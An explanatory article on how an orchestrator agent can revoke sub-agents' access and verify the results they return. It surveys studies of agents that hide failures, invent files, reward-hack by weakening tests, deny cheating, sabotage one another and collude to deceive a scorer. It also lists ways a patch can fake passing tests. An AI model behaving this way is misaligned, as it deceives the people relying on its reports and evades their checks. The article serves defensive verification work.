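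In another test, Liu and colleagues let an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini choose its own actions on ten file and database tasks, then withdrew its permission after its first tool call. When the withdrawal reached the gateways, they refused all 31 later calls. When it stopped at the receiver, the gateways allowed all 344 later calls, which made 145 changes. The numbers of calls differ so much partly because an agent may give up after a refusal. The agent completed only 4 of the 60 task runs in the whole experiment, so a more capable agent might behave differently.

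The researchers conclude that a "revoked" status should state which gateways have confirmed the revocation and which changes someone has looked for. Even then, the status covers only the listed gateways and the period observed. If each gateway's copy of the permission had carried an expiry time, access would eventually have ended at the four cut-off gateways too.

### Fencing tokens

A single service can reject some late writes without collecting evidence from every other service. With each new grant for a resource, the issuer includes a number, called a *fencing token*, that is higher than the last one. The service stores the highest number it has received and rejects any write with a lower one.

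Suppose the first repair sub-agent has number 41 and its token expires at 10:15. At 10:16 the orchestrator gives the repair to a second sub-agent, number 42, which pushes its patch at 10:18. The host records 42. When the build service tries to push the first patch with number 41 at 10:21, the host rejects it because 41 is lower than 42. The host can do this without comparing clocks or having a record of the build job.

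This works only if the number stays with the job. In the original example, the build service pushed with its own token and sent nothing to show the host that the job came from an old grant. The build service would have to store 41 with the job and include it in the push. If it attached its own latest number instead, the push would appear to come from a current grant.

The host could also accept the old job before the second sub-agent's first push. If the job arrived at 10:17, the host would still have 41 on record and would accept it. The issuer can prevent this by sending the host the new minimum before giving out number 42. This is close to the barrier in Zhu and Wang, whose test program stores the lowest epoch each service will accept.

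A separate number for every grant suits work that only one agent should do at a time. If two sub-agents are meant to share the branch, the one with the higher number will lock out the other as soon as it writes. An epoch number avoids this because all current sub-agents can use the same number, and the issuer raises it only when their shared authority ends. Neither kind of number stops a sub-agent from reading after its grant ends unless the service also checks the number on reads.

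### Results that arrive after expiry

A late result differs from a late write because sending text to the orchestrator requires no access to the repository. If the sub-agent finishes the patch at 10:17 and sends it as text, the expired token doesn't prevent delivery. The patch is still provisional, so the orchestrator has time to decide what to do with it.

The orchestrator can reject the patch. This is the default in the draft Model Context Protocol rules, which say that a client should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled the request. Rejection is sensible if the developer has dropped the release or a second sub-agent has already repaired the fault. It wastes good work if the sub-agent was only slow. The orchestrator still has to look for side effects after rejecting the patch.

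The orchestrator can hold the patch where no automatic job will run it. This is useful when the orchestrator doesn't know whether the task is still open, for example because the developer hasn't answered a question. A held result needs its own deadline so that it isn't forgotten.

Alternatively, the orchestrator can check the patch again under a new grant. Lateness is weak evidence about the quality of the code, but the branch may have changed since the sub-agent ran its tests. So the orchestrator should apply the patch to the current version, run the tests itself, and get new permission to push.

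Retrying the work can duplicate a side effect. For example, a purchase request that timed out may still have gone through, so sending it again could result in a second purchase. Under the Model Context Protocol, if the connection carrying a reply breaks, the client has to resend the request with a new identifier, so the service can't use that identifier to recognise the repeat. Before retrying, the orchestrator should check with the service that would have made the change whether the first attempt succeeded.

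## How often do agents return wrong or false reports?

Published rates range from under 1% to more than 90%. They differ so much because researchers measured several kinds of failure, on models of different ages, often in situations designed to provoke failure.

Suppose the sub-agent in the branch repair returns a bad patch with the report "all tests pass". The bad result could have any of four causes:

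| Cause | What the sub-agent did | Is the report true? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Wrote a patch that passes the tests but breaks a date calculation that no test covers | Yes |
| False account of the work | Could not start the test program and reported a pass anyway | Only by luck |
| Cheating on the measure of success | Deleted the failing test | Yes |
| Manipulation by something it read | Followed a stranger's hidden instruction to copy passwords into the patch | Yes |

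An orchestrator that checked only whether a report was true would miss three of the four causes. The causes can also combine, for example when a sub-agent cheats and then denies it. How often the last cause, prompt injection, occurs depends on attackers as well as on the model.

### Honest errors in delegated documents

The largest study of honest error comes from Microsoft Research. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives when a model edits it repeatedly. The test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including Python code, accounting and music notation.

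Grading thousands of edits by hand would be expensive, so the researchers chose edits that a second edit can reverse. In one example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, the same model merges the files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original accounts. A program written for each field compares the result with the original and gives a score. The recipe program ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but penalises a change to 800 g.

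Each full run had ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The table gives average scores for four of the 19 models and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
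| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

On average, the top three models lost about a quarter of the content, and all 19 lost about half. Occasional large losses accounted for about 80% of the total. A model could return a nearly perfect document several times and then ruin a large part of it, so an orchestrator that checks only the first few results may trust a sub-agent too much. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice.

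A sub-agent often makes only one edit, so the scores after two edits are a better guide to its work than the scores after 20. Even so, 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs had a large loss in the first round trip. The scores after 20 edits apply better to a chain of sub-agents that edit the same file in turn.

When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code, the models' final scores fell by six points on average. GPT-5.4 dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%. With tools, the models processed two to five times as much text, and they more often rewrote files directly than changed them with a program. The researchers built only basic tools, so better ones might reverse the result.

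The amount of material mattered more. For GPT-5.4, making the documents ten times longer lowered the final score from 91.4% to 59.9%. Leaving out related but unnecessary files raised it from 71.5% to 77.8%. This is a reason for an orchestrator to pass on only the files a task needs.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the test as a stress test with little human checking between steps. The researchers did not measure whether the models completed their tasks or satisfied users, and they expect that verification steps in real products can reduce the damage. They point out that Python files lost less than 1% on average, so the branch repair is among the safer kinds of work. Outside Python, most models fell short of the 98% score the paper requires for delegation, and the best model reached it in only 11 of the 52 fields.

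Newer models probably do better, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 came out only 16 months apart. The study can't show whether a model would have admitted its mistakes, because the researchers scored only the documents.

### False accounts of failed work

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied what agents report after something has gone wrong. They borrow the idea of *upward deception* from research on human organisations, where subordinates hide bad news from their superiors. Their formal definition is

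Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, τ is the complete record of what the agent did, and R is its final report. The function Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so upward deception occurs when the report indicates success but the record shows that the task failed. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

The researchers wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and put an ordinary obstacle in each one. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody asked the agents to lie, and the researchers removed wording that explicitly pressured them. GPT-5 judged the answers.

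| Obstacle | Behaviour counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Answers without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | Hides the failed download | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
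| There is no download tool | Invents the file | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
| The requested file does not exist online | Hides the failure | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
| The requested file does not exist online | Invents the file | 45.0% | 0–70% |

One agent had to find a dose of the drug Xarelto in a document. It recorded "Dose found: None" in its log but gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Other agents took figures from a different file and presented them as coming from the official one. In the worst cases, agents made up whole medical records or policy reports and saved them under the requested names, so no file appeared to be missing. They then analysed these files as if they had downloaded them.

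The log in the Xarelto case is evidence that the agent had noticed the failure, which separates the case from an ordinary mistake. But the researchers picked such cases as illustrations, and the rates in the table include any failure to mention the obstacle, whatever the reason. The count of invented files is lenient, because an agent was considered honest if its answer or the file contained any hint that the content was made up. GPT-5 often wrote substitute files too, but it labelled them, so it scored 0% when the requested file did not exist.

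Every task contained an obstacle, so these concealment rates apply only to tasks that went wrong. If a sub-agent meets such an obstacle in 5% of its tasks and hides it 60% of the time, 3% of all its reports are false.

The wording of the request had a large effect on concealment. Many of the reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement for three of the worst models, concealment fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Orchestrators often require fixed formats so that software can process the results, but agents are more likely to guess when the format has no place for "I could not open the file". Asking only for the download, with no follow-up task, reduced concealment by 2.5 to 20 points, though the agents invented files about as often as before.

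An explicit instruction to report problems and not to guess also reduced concealment, from 63.8% to 25% for a DeepSeek model, from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi K2, and from 77.5% to 30% for GLM-4.5. For the machine-learning conference ICML, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a test that gave the agent a tool for reporting failure. When the agent's reading tool was broken, concealment fell from 92.5% to 25%. When a similar file was nearby, it fell only from 52.5% to 45%, perhaps because an agent that has found another source may not treat the task as failed.

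### Cheating on the measure of success

An agent cheats, or *reward hacks*, when it passes the test of success without doing the job the test was meant to measure. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

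Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build-file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The result would have passed a check because the space had been freed, and the harm was a side effect. Gray Swan's cheating rates therefore cover more than false results, and they don't measure how often agents lie.

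Differences of a few percentage points between models may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be due to chance. A low cheating rate doesn't mean a model resists manipulation. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest on Gray Swan's separate test of prompt injection.

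The rate can vary greatly with the choice of tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, in which an agent must break into a system and retrieve a secret text. Without any warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution on the internet or reading the answer from the test's own files. Only 26.1% of attempts were honest successes. An orchestrator that took every correct answer as proof of honest work would have been wrong about more than a third of them. NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs it examined from Cybench, a public set of such exercises.

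Kouremetis also tested instructions not to cheat. The strictest version listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under the instructions. Some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure, so banning one shortcut may push an agent towards another.

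Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. An orchestrator therefore can't rely on a sub-agent's answer when it asks whether the sub-agent cheated. UK AISI counts a model as cheating only if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid, which is a narrower definition than Gray Swan's. A second model searched the full logs for cheating and may have missed some, so the institute treats its rates as minimums.

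### Errors that spread between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure in three groups. One group covers verification failures, in which agents stop too early, check little or nothing, or check incorrectly. In one example, agents wrote a chess program and checked that the code compiled, but not that it followed the rules of chess. The paper's failure frequencies are out of date because the models it studied were much weaker than current ones, but the verification category still fits an orchestrator that accepts "all tests pass" without running the tests.

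In a more recent experiment, in August 2026, Anthropic tested a model in a position like an orchestrator's. The model had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it could not observe. It relied on partly overlapping reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the model that a source might be unreliable, but it could detect the lies by comparing the reports. Claude Mythos 5 made the right decision about 85% of the time even as the scout lied more often, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. If an orchestrator gives each part of a job to a single sub-agent, it has no overlapping reports to compare, so even the best model could not detect lies this way.

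A report can also mislead by leaving something out. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups that chose wrongly did so because agents either did not mention what only they knew or gave way once the others agreed. A sub-agent could similarly notice a decisive detail but leave it out of its report because it seemed minor.

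The most hostile behaviour came from agents with conflicting instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program falsely report itself as TypeScript, so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

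In 98% of Mythos 5's runs, the agents eventually agreed to a truce, although some had first locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. These agents were equals with no orchestrator, but an orchestrator could accidentally create the same conflict by giving two sub-agents incompatible jobs on one branch.

Cheating can also spread through a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record.

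Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection. Most agents copied a cheat that carried only the label "rejected". After an AI reviewer had rejected it, however, 34% cheated, which is far below 94% and about the same as the rate with an empty record. Cheating also carried over to new work, as 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An orchestrator that rejects a sub-agent's cheat should therefore also keep it out of anything the next sub-agent will read.

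Something similar happened in July 2026, outside a planned experiment. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board and looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Do these rates apply to sub-agents?

None of these studies measured how often a sub-agent gives its orchestrator a false report. The agents in the upward-deception study and in Gray Swan's scenarios worked for a user, the document study simulated a person who delegates edits, and Vaid's agents were teammates. In Anthropic's scout experiment, one agent depended on reports from others, but a script wrote those reports, so the experiment measured only how well a model detects lies. Cemri and colleagues examined systems in which agents passed work to each other, but they classified the failures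 of whole systems and did not count false reports.

The behaviour probably carries over to sub-agents better than the exact rates do. A sub-agent receives a written request and returns a final message, much as the agents did for users in Guo and colleagues' study, and it may be unable to tell whether a person or a program wrote the request. Fixed answer formats and chained tasks, which increased concealment in that study, are common when software delegates work. But the models studied are now more than a year old, and most routine jobs contain neither a broken tool nor an easy way to cheat.

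Even a low rate matters in a large team. If each sub-agent cheats with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n sub-agents cheats is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 sub-agents, the chance that at least one cheats is about 15% at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, and about 57% at Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 4.1%. With 999 sub-agents at the 0.8% rate, the expected number of cheats is about eight. Gray Swan's scenarios give agents a chance to cheat, so the rates for ordinary work may be lower. The 15% and 57% figures also assume that sub-agents act independently, but those that share a record do not. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

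## Which results can be checked by running, comparing or proving them?

An orchestrator can check a result mechanically if it can specify in advance a condition that a program can evaluate. This is often possible for code, calculations, data conversions and mathematical proofs. It usually isn't possible for a logo or a summary of a debate, so another model or a person has to judge those. Agents sometimes hide failures or cheat, so it helps that a mechanical check doesn't rely on the sub-agent's report, although it tests only the condition that someone wrote.

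### Writing the check before delegating

Tomašev and colleagues propose *contract-first decomposition*, in which an orchestrator delegates a task only if the outcome can be verified precisely. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the orchestrator keeps dividing the task until each part can be checked by an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

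"Prepare the release" has no test, but the orchestrator can divide it into fixing the failing test, updating the version number and writing the release notes. A program can check the fix and the version number. It can also check that the notes mention every change, but not that customers will understand them. Someone still has to judge that, even if the task is divided further.

The orchestrator should fix the check before the work starts. If it writes the check after reading the patch, it may test only the cases that the patch handles. Suppose the failing test in the branch repair expects an invoice dated 31 January to be due one month later, on 28 February, but the code returns 3 March. A contract for the repair could look like this:

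| Term | Branch repair |
|---|---|
| Input | Commit 7c1e (one saved version of the code) and version 2.4 of the date library |
| Output | A patch, or a statement that the repair failed and why |
| Permitted changes | Files in the billing folder, but no tests, build settings or libraries |
| Checks | The patch applies to commit 7c1e; the failing test fails without the patch and passes with it; all 412 original tests pass in a clean copy; due dates are correct for other dates that the sub-agent hasn't seen |
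| Side effects | Changes to a disposable test database only |
| Limits | Two attempts, ending at 10:15 |

The sub-agent can run most of these checks itself and correct its work before sending it, but the orchestrator has to run them again. The grant has to enforce the limit on side effects, because testing the patch can't show that the sub-agent changed nothing else.

Writing a contract takes effort, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, low-risk tasks may not be worth it.

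### Format, consistency and records

The easiest check is whether the output has the right form. A program can confirm almost instantly that the reply contains a valid patch that applies to commit 7c1e. This catches an empty reply or an explanation sent instead of a patch, but a patch that deletes the billing code would still pass. The format also needs a place for the sub-agent to report failure.

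A consistency check compares the output with the input. For the patch, a program can list the changed files and reject any outside the billing folder. If a sub-agent sorts 500 ledger entries into categories, the result should contain 500 entries with the same total. That catches most lost or altered entries, but it can miss errors that cancel out and doesn't detect entries in the wrong category.

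Some work should also leave records, such as a test log or a downloaded file. A missing log suggests that the sub-agent never ran the tests. Finding a log is weaker evidence that it did, because some agents fabricate files. The log is more reliable if the build service wrote it and the sub-agent couldn't edit it, but it still shows only that the tests ran on some version of the code and how they ended.

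### Tests, and how a patch can weaken them

When the orchestrator runs the tests in a clean copy, it should also run the failing test without the patch. If the test passes there too, the original failure may have been intermittent. For a test that fails at random in 30% of runs, a useless patch has a 70% chance of passing once and a 17% chance of passing five times in a row.

The sub-agent can also get a pass without repairing the code. In this example, it could:

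- change the expected date in the test from 28 February to 3 March
- mark the test as one to skip
- edit the build settings so that the test program always reports success
- add a line to the billing code that returns 28 February whenever the invoice date is 31 January

If the orchestrator restores the original tests and build settings before the run, the changed date, the skipped test and the edited settings have no effect. The special case for 31 January still makes the test pass, because it is in the code the sub-agent was supposed to change. A test with another date can expose it. For example, an invoice dated 31 March should be due on 30 April, but the unrepaired code would return 1 May.

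Running the tests also runs the sub-agent's code, which could delete files or interfere with the test program. The orchestrator should therefore run the tests in a sandbox that contains none of the orchestrator's tokens. Even if the code doesn't interfere, a pass covers only the inputs that somebody thought to test.

### Recomputing the answer

The orchestrator can also redo the work by another method and compare the answers. For example, it could use a separate program to calculate the due date for every day of the next ten years, then compare those roughly 3,650 dates with the ones the patched code produces. This covers many more dates than the tests do, but it checks only the behaviour that the separate program reproduces.

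Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to check. Tasks like this suit delegation because the orchestrator can confirm the answer without repeating the search.

Recomputing a result doesn't reveal a mistake that both calculations contain. If both programs treat "one month" as 30 days, they will produce the same wrong date. Two copies of one model may well misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues describe schemes in which several agents work on a task and those that give the majority answer receive a reward. Such a scheme rewards a wrong answer if most of the agents make the same mistake.

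### Formal proof and the Fermat runs

A formal proof can cover every case at once. Someone writes the claim in a precise language, and the sub-agent writes a proof in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program then checks each step. In the proof language Lean, this program is called the *kernel*. The orchestrator doesn't need to understand the proof or trust the sub-agent that wrote it.

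Anthropic's run with 1,000 agents is close to a pure case of contract-first delegation. According to Martin, Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones) and the definitions those statements used. The agents also received a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas (smaller results) from an earlier run. Each agent checked its proofs with Lean's tools before submitting them to the grader. Apart from naming one agent as the lead, Anthropic left the agents to organise themselves, which is less risky when the output is strictly checked.

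The agents had more to decide in the earlier run, in August 2026. Dozens of them worked for 11 days on Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could split a statement into smaller ones, prove that these implied the original, and leave them for others to prove.

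Because the agents wrote these intermediate statements themselves, some were false. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one false lemma got past a reviewer that had argued for a particular case without computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. A false lemma wastes time, but it has no valid proof, so it shouldn't end up in the finished theorem.

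When the platform marked the theorem as proved, one agent advised describing it as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, assuming the statements it relied on were true. A proof of A that relies on B and a proof of B that relies on A could therefore both pass, although together they prove nothing. For this reason, the recheck included a search for circular dependencies. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project.

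Parts that pass their own checks must also cover the whole task when combined. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads another project to formalize the theorem, compiled the code and confirmed the result with a separate tool. He explains on his blog, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the new argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, and that an earlier computer-checked proof covers the smaller ones. If the two had left a gap, Lean would have rejected the final theorem. An orchestrator that assembles a release needs to write a check for the complete release to get the same protection.

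### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean's official guide, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, lists checks of increasing strength and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

| Check | Example of a problem it catches |
|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | The proof of this theorem is unfinished |
| List of axioms | The theorem relies on an unfinished proof or an extra assumption elsewhere |
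| Replay of the stored proofs through the kernel | A program added a theorem without a kernel check |
| Comparator | The submission changed the meaning of the statement |

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed why the tick marks aren't enough. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short bogus proof that received them. The proof exploited a disagreement between two ways of evaluating the same expression. When asked for one byte of a text at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole text. The proof used both answers to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

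The fault was outside the kernel. A list of the proof's axioms exposed the trick, because it contained Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth that brought in the compiled code. The developers resolved the disagreement within five days of the report.

The comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and compares it with a trusted file that contains the intended statement. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, a theorem that passes has the same statement as the trusted file, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by the kernel. Anthropic ran this tool on the August proof, and a separately written kernel also accepted every part.

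Changing the statement to be proved is the mathematical equivalent of weakening a test. In a sample response from the AI company Axiom Math's proof-checking tool, the task is to prove 2 = 2 and the submission proves 1 = 1. The proof is valid, but the tool rejects it because it proves the wrong statement.

No comparison can show that the trusted statement means what its author intended. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short enough for many people to read, and the August build also derived the version in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Other statements are easier to get wrong. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers in Lean, so a familiar-looking formula can have an unexpected meaning.

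The names of several intermediate theorems in the August proof can also mislead, because the theorems are restricted versions of the famous results whose names they share. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

In the branch repair, a specification might define the due date as 30 days after the invoice date when the company promises customers one month. A sub-agent could then prove that its code meets the specification, and the code would still produce invoices with wrong due dates.

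### VeriMAP

An orchestrator that delegates many different tasks has to write most of its checks itself. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how well a model can do this. Their system, VeriMAP, uses a strong model to plan and a cheaper one to do the work.

The planner divides a task into steps, names the inputs and outputs of each, and writes *verification functions* for every step. Some are short Python programs that might check whether an answer is a positive number. Others are instructions for a model, such as to check that a summary mentions the charges in a court case. The cheaper model receives only its own step and the material it needs.

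A result must pass every function for its step. If it fails, the worker receives the error and tries again, up to three attempts in all. If the step still fails, the planner writes a new plan and the work restarts, with a limit of five rounds.

The researchers compared VeriMAP with a single agent and with simpler teams. In the table, GPT-4.1 was the single agent and the planner, and GPT-4o mini did the work in the teams. In the generic check, a model judged whether the output matched the step's instructions. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

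| Benchmark | Single agent | Team, no checks | Team, generic check | VeriMAP, one plan | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news) | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 93.6 |
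| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 32.0 | 41.2 |

On every benchmark, splitting the work without checking it did worse than using the single agent. On the competition problems, the generic check raised the team's score by 7.6 points, and VeriMAP scored another 12.2 points higher. Replanning after failures accounted for 9.2 points of VeriMAP's score. The comparison with the generic check doesn't isolate the effect of the verification functions, because VeriMAP also required named, structured outputs, which the simpler teams didn't use.

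VeriMAP's advantage over the single agent was often small. It was 0.4 points on the competition problems, and the four-point lead on the harder programs was a difference of three tasks out of 74. With OpenAI's o3 as both planner and single agent, the lead on the competition problems grew to 9.8 points. But on the news questions, VeriMAP with o3 scored 55.8%, ten points below the team with the generic check. All these models are now old, so the comparisons between methods are more useful than the scores.

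Xu and colleagues also counted how often the checks were wrong. On the harder programs, replacing the generic check with the planner's functions reduced false acceptances from 71.6% to 23.0% but raised false rejections from zero to 21.6%. These figures appear to be shares of all tasks. If so, the generic check accepted every answer, since it correctly accepted 28.4% and wrongly accepted the other 71.6%.

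On the competition problems, VeriMAP got 58.8% of the answers wrong and falsely accepted 55.4% of all answers, which implies that about 94% of its wrong answers had passed the checks. This is partly because the system tries again when a check catches a bad answer, so most of the wrong answers left at the end are ones the checks missed.

Retries also give a bad result more chances to pass. If a check accepts a bad result 10% of the time and the worker can't do the task, the chance of a false acceptance is 27% after three independent attempts. After 15 attempts (three under each of five plans), it is 79%. This is one reason to limit the number of attempts in the contract.

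### Signed attestations

Sometimes an orchestrator can't run a check itself because the data is private or an agent further down the chain did the work. It may then have to rely on an *attestation*, a signed statement about the work. A valid signature shows which key holder signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.

Suppose orchestrator A gives the repair to sub-agent B, which asks agent C to run the tests. Under the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, the evidence passes up the chain like this:

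1. C runs the tests and signs a statement of the result, which should identify the exact patch and tests.
2. B checks C's work, perhaps by rerunning some of the tests, and sends A the patch with C's statement and its own.
3. A checks B's patch. It also checks that C's signature is valid and that the statement refers to this patch.

A doesn't supervise C directly, so it depends on B's ability to do so. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could certify B's checking process. If C returns a bad result 5% of the time and B misses one in ten of those, 0.5% of the test results that reach A are bad and have valid signatures. A could lower that figure by rerunning the tests, but not by checking the signatures.

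A signature from C is also weak evidence if B controls C's key. In the Agent Identity Protocol, for example, an agent that delegates to a short-lived sub-agent creates that sub-agent's keys. If B keeps a copy, it can sign as C without starting a test agent. A should find out who issued each key before counting C's statement as a second opinion.

Attestations are more useful for assigning responsibility. If a bad test result causes a loss, A can hold B liable under their agreement, and B can then seek compensation from C. This doesn't repair the release, but it may encourage agents' owners to check more carefully.

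### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. Suppose a hospital's agent has to report the average length of stay to an outside orchestrator that isn't allowed to see patients' records. The two sides agree on a program and on a fingerprint of the records, a short code computed from their contents. The agent runs the program and returns the average with a proof, which the orchestrator checks. A valid proof shows that the agreed program produced this average from records with that fingerprint.

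This is stronger than a signature, because the agent can't get a false calculation accepted by signing it. But even with a valid proof, the average would be misleading if the records were incomplete or the program counted a transfer between wards as a new stay. The proof also doesn't rule out that the agent did something else, such as send the records to someone.

In the branch repair, a sub-agent could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular test program ran on its patch and reported 412 passes. The proof would still be valid if the sub-agent had weakened the test program. The orchestrator can also read the code and run the tests itself, so it has little reason to ask for such a proof. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when the orchestrator can't see the data or when repeating the calculation would take too much computation.

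### Changes between the check and the use

A check applies to one version of the output, tested with one version of everything it depends on. If the output or a dependency changes before the orchestrator uses the result, the approval may no longer hold. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project before it runs the project's code, but in versions before 1.0.111, the code could run before the user had accepted. Anthropic has fixed the flaw, but it shows that a check needs to block the action until the check has finished.

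The orchestrator can compare Git commit identifiers to confirm that it is merging the exact version it tested. Git computes each identifier from the commit's contents, so any change produces a different one.

A patch that passed its tests can fail later because other code has changed. Suppose the patch calls a function named `add_month` and passes every test at 10:10. At 10:11 a colleague renames the function on the main branch and updates all the existing calls. Git may merge the two changes without reporting a conflict, because they affect different lines, but the combined program fails when it reaches the old name. The orchestrator should therefore test the combined version and update the main branch only if nobody has changed it in the meantime. If somebody has, the orchestrator has to combine and test again.

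On a busy branch, this can take many attempts. If other changes arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average, a five-minute test has a 61% chance of finishing before the next change. If they arrive once a minute, the chance is 0.7%, and the orchestrator would need about 150 attempts on average. Large projects often avoid these repeated attempts with a queue, in which a program tests and merges changes in a fixed order.

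Prove2Me reduced the problem by keeping statements and proofs in separate files. Each proof depended only on the statements of other theorems, so an agent could rewrite one theorem's proof without invalidating other proofs that used the theorem. Ordinary software can get some of the same benefit if agents agree on what each part accepts and returns and don't change that agreement during the job.

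The acceptance record should also identify the tools and libraries used in the check. When the August proof moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and the matching library, 5,672 of its 29,511 proof files needed individual repair, although the mathematics was the same. In the branch repair, a pass with version 2.4 of the date library is only weak evidence that the code would pass with version 2.5.

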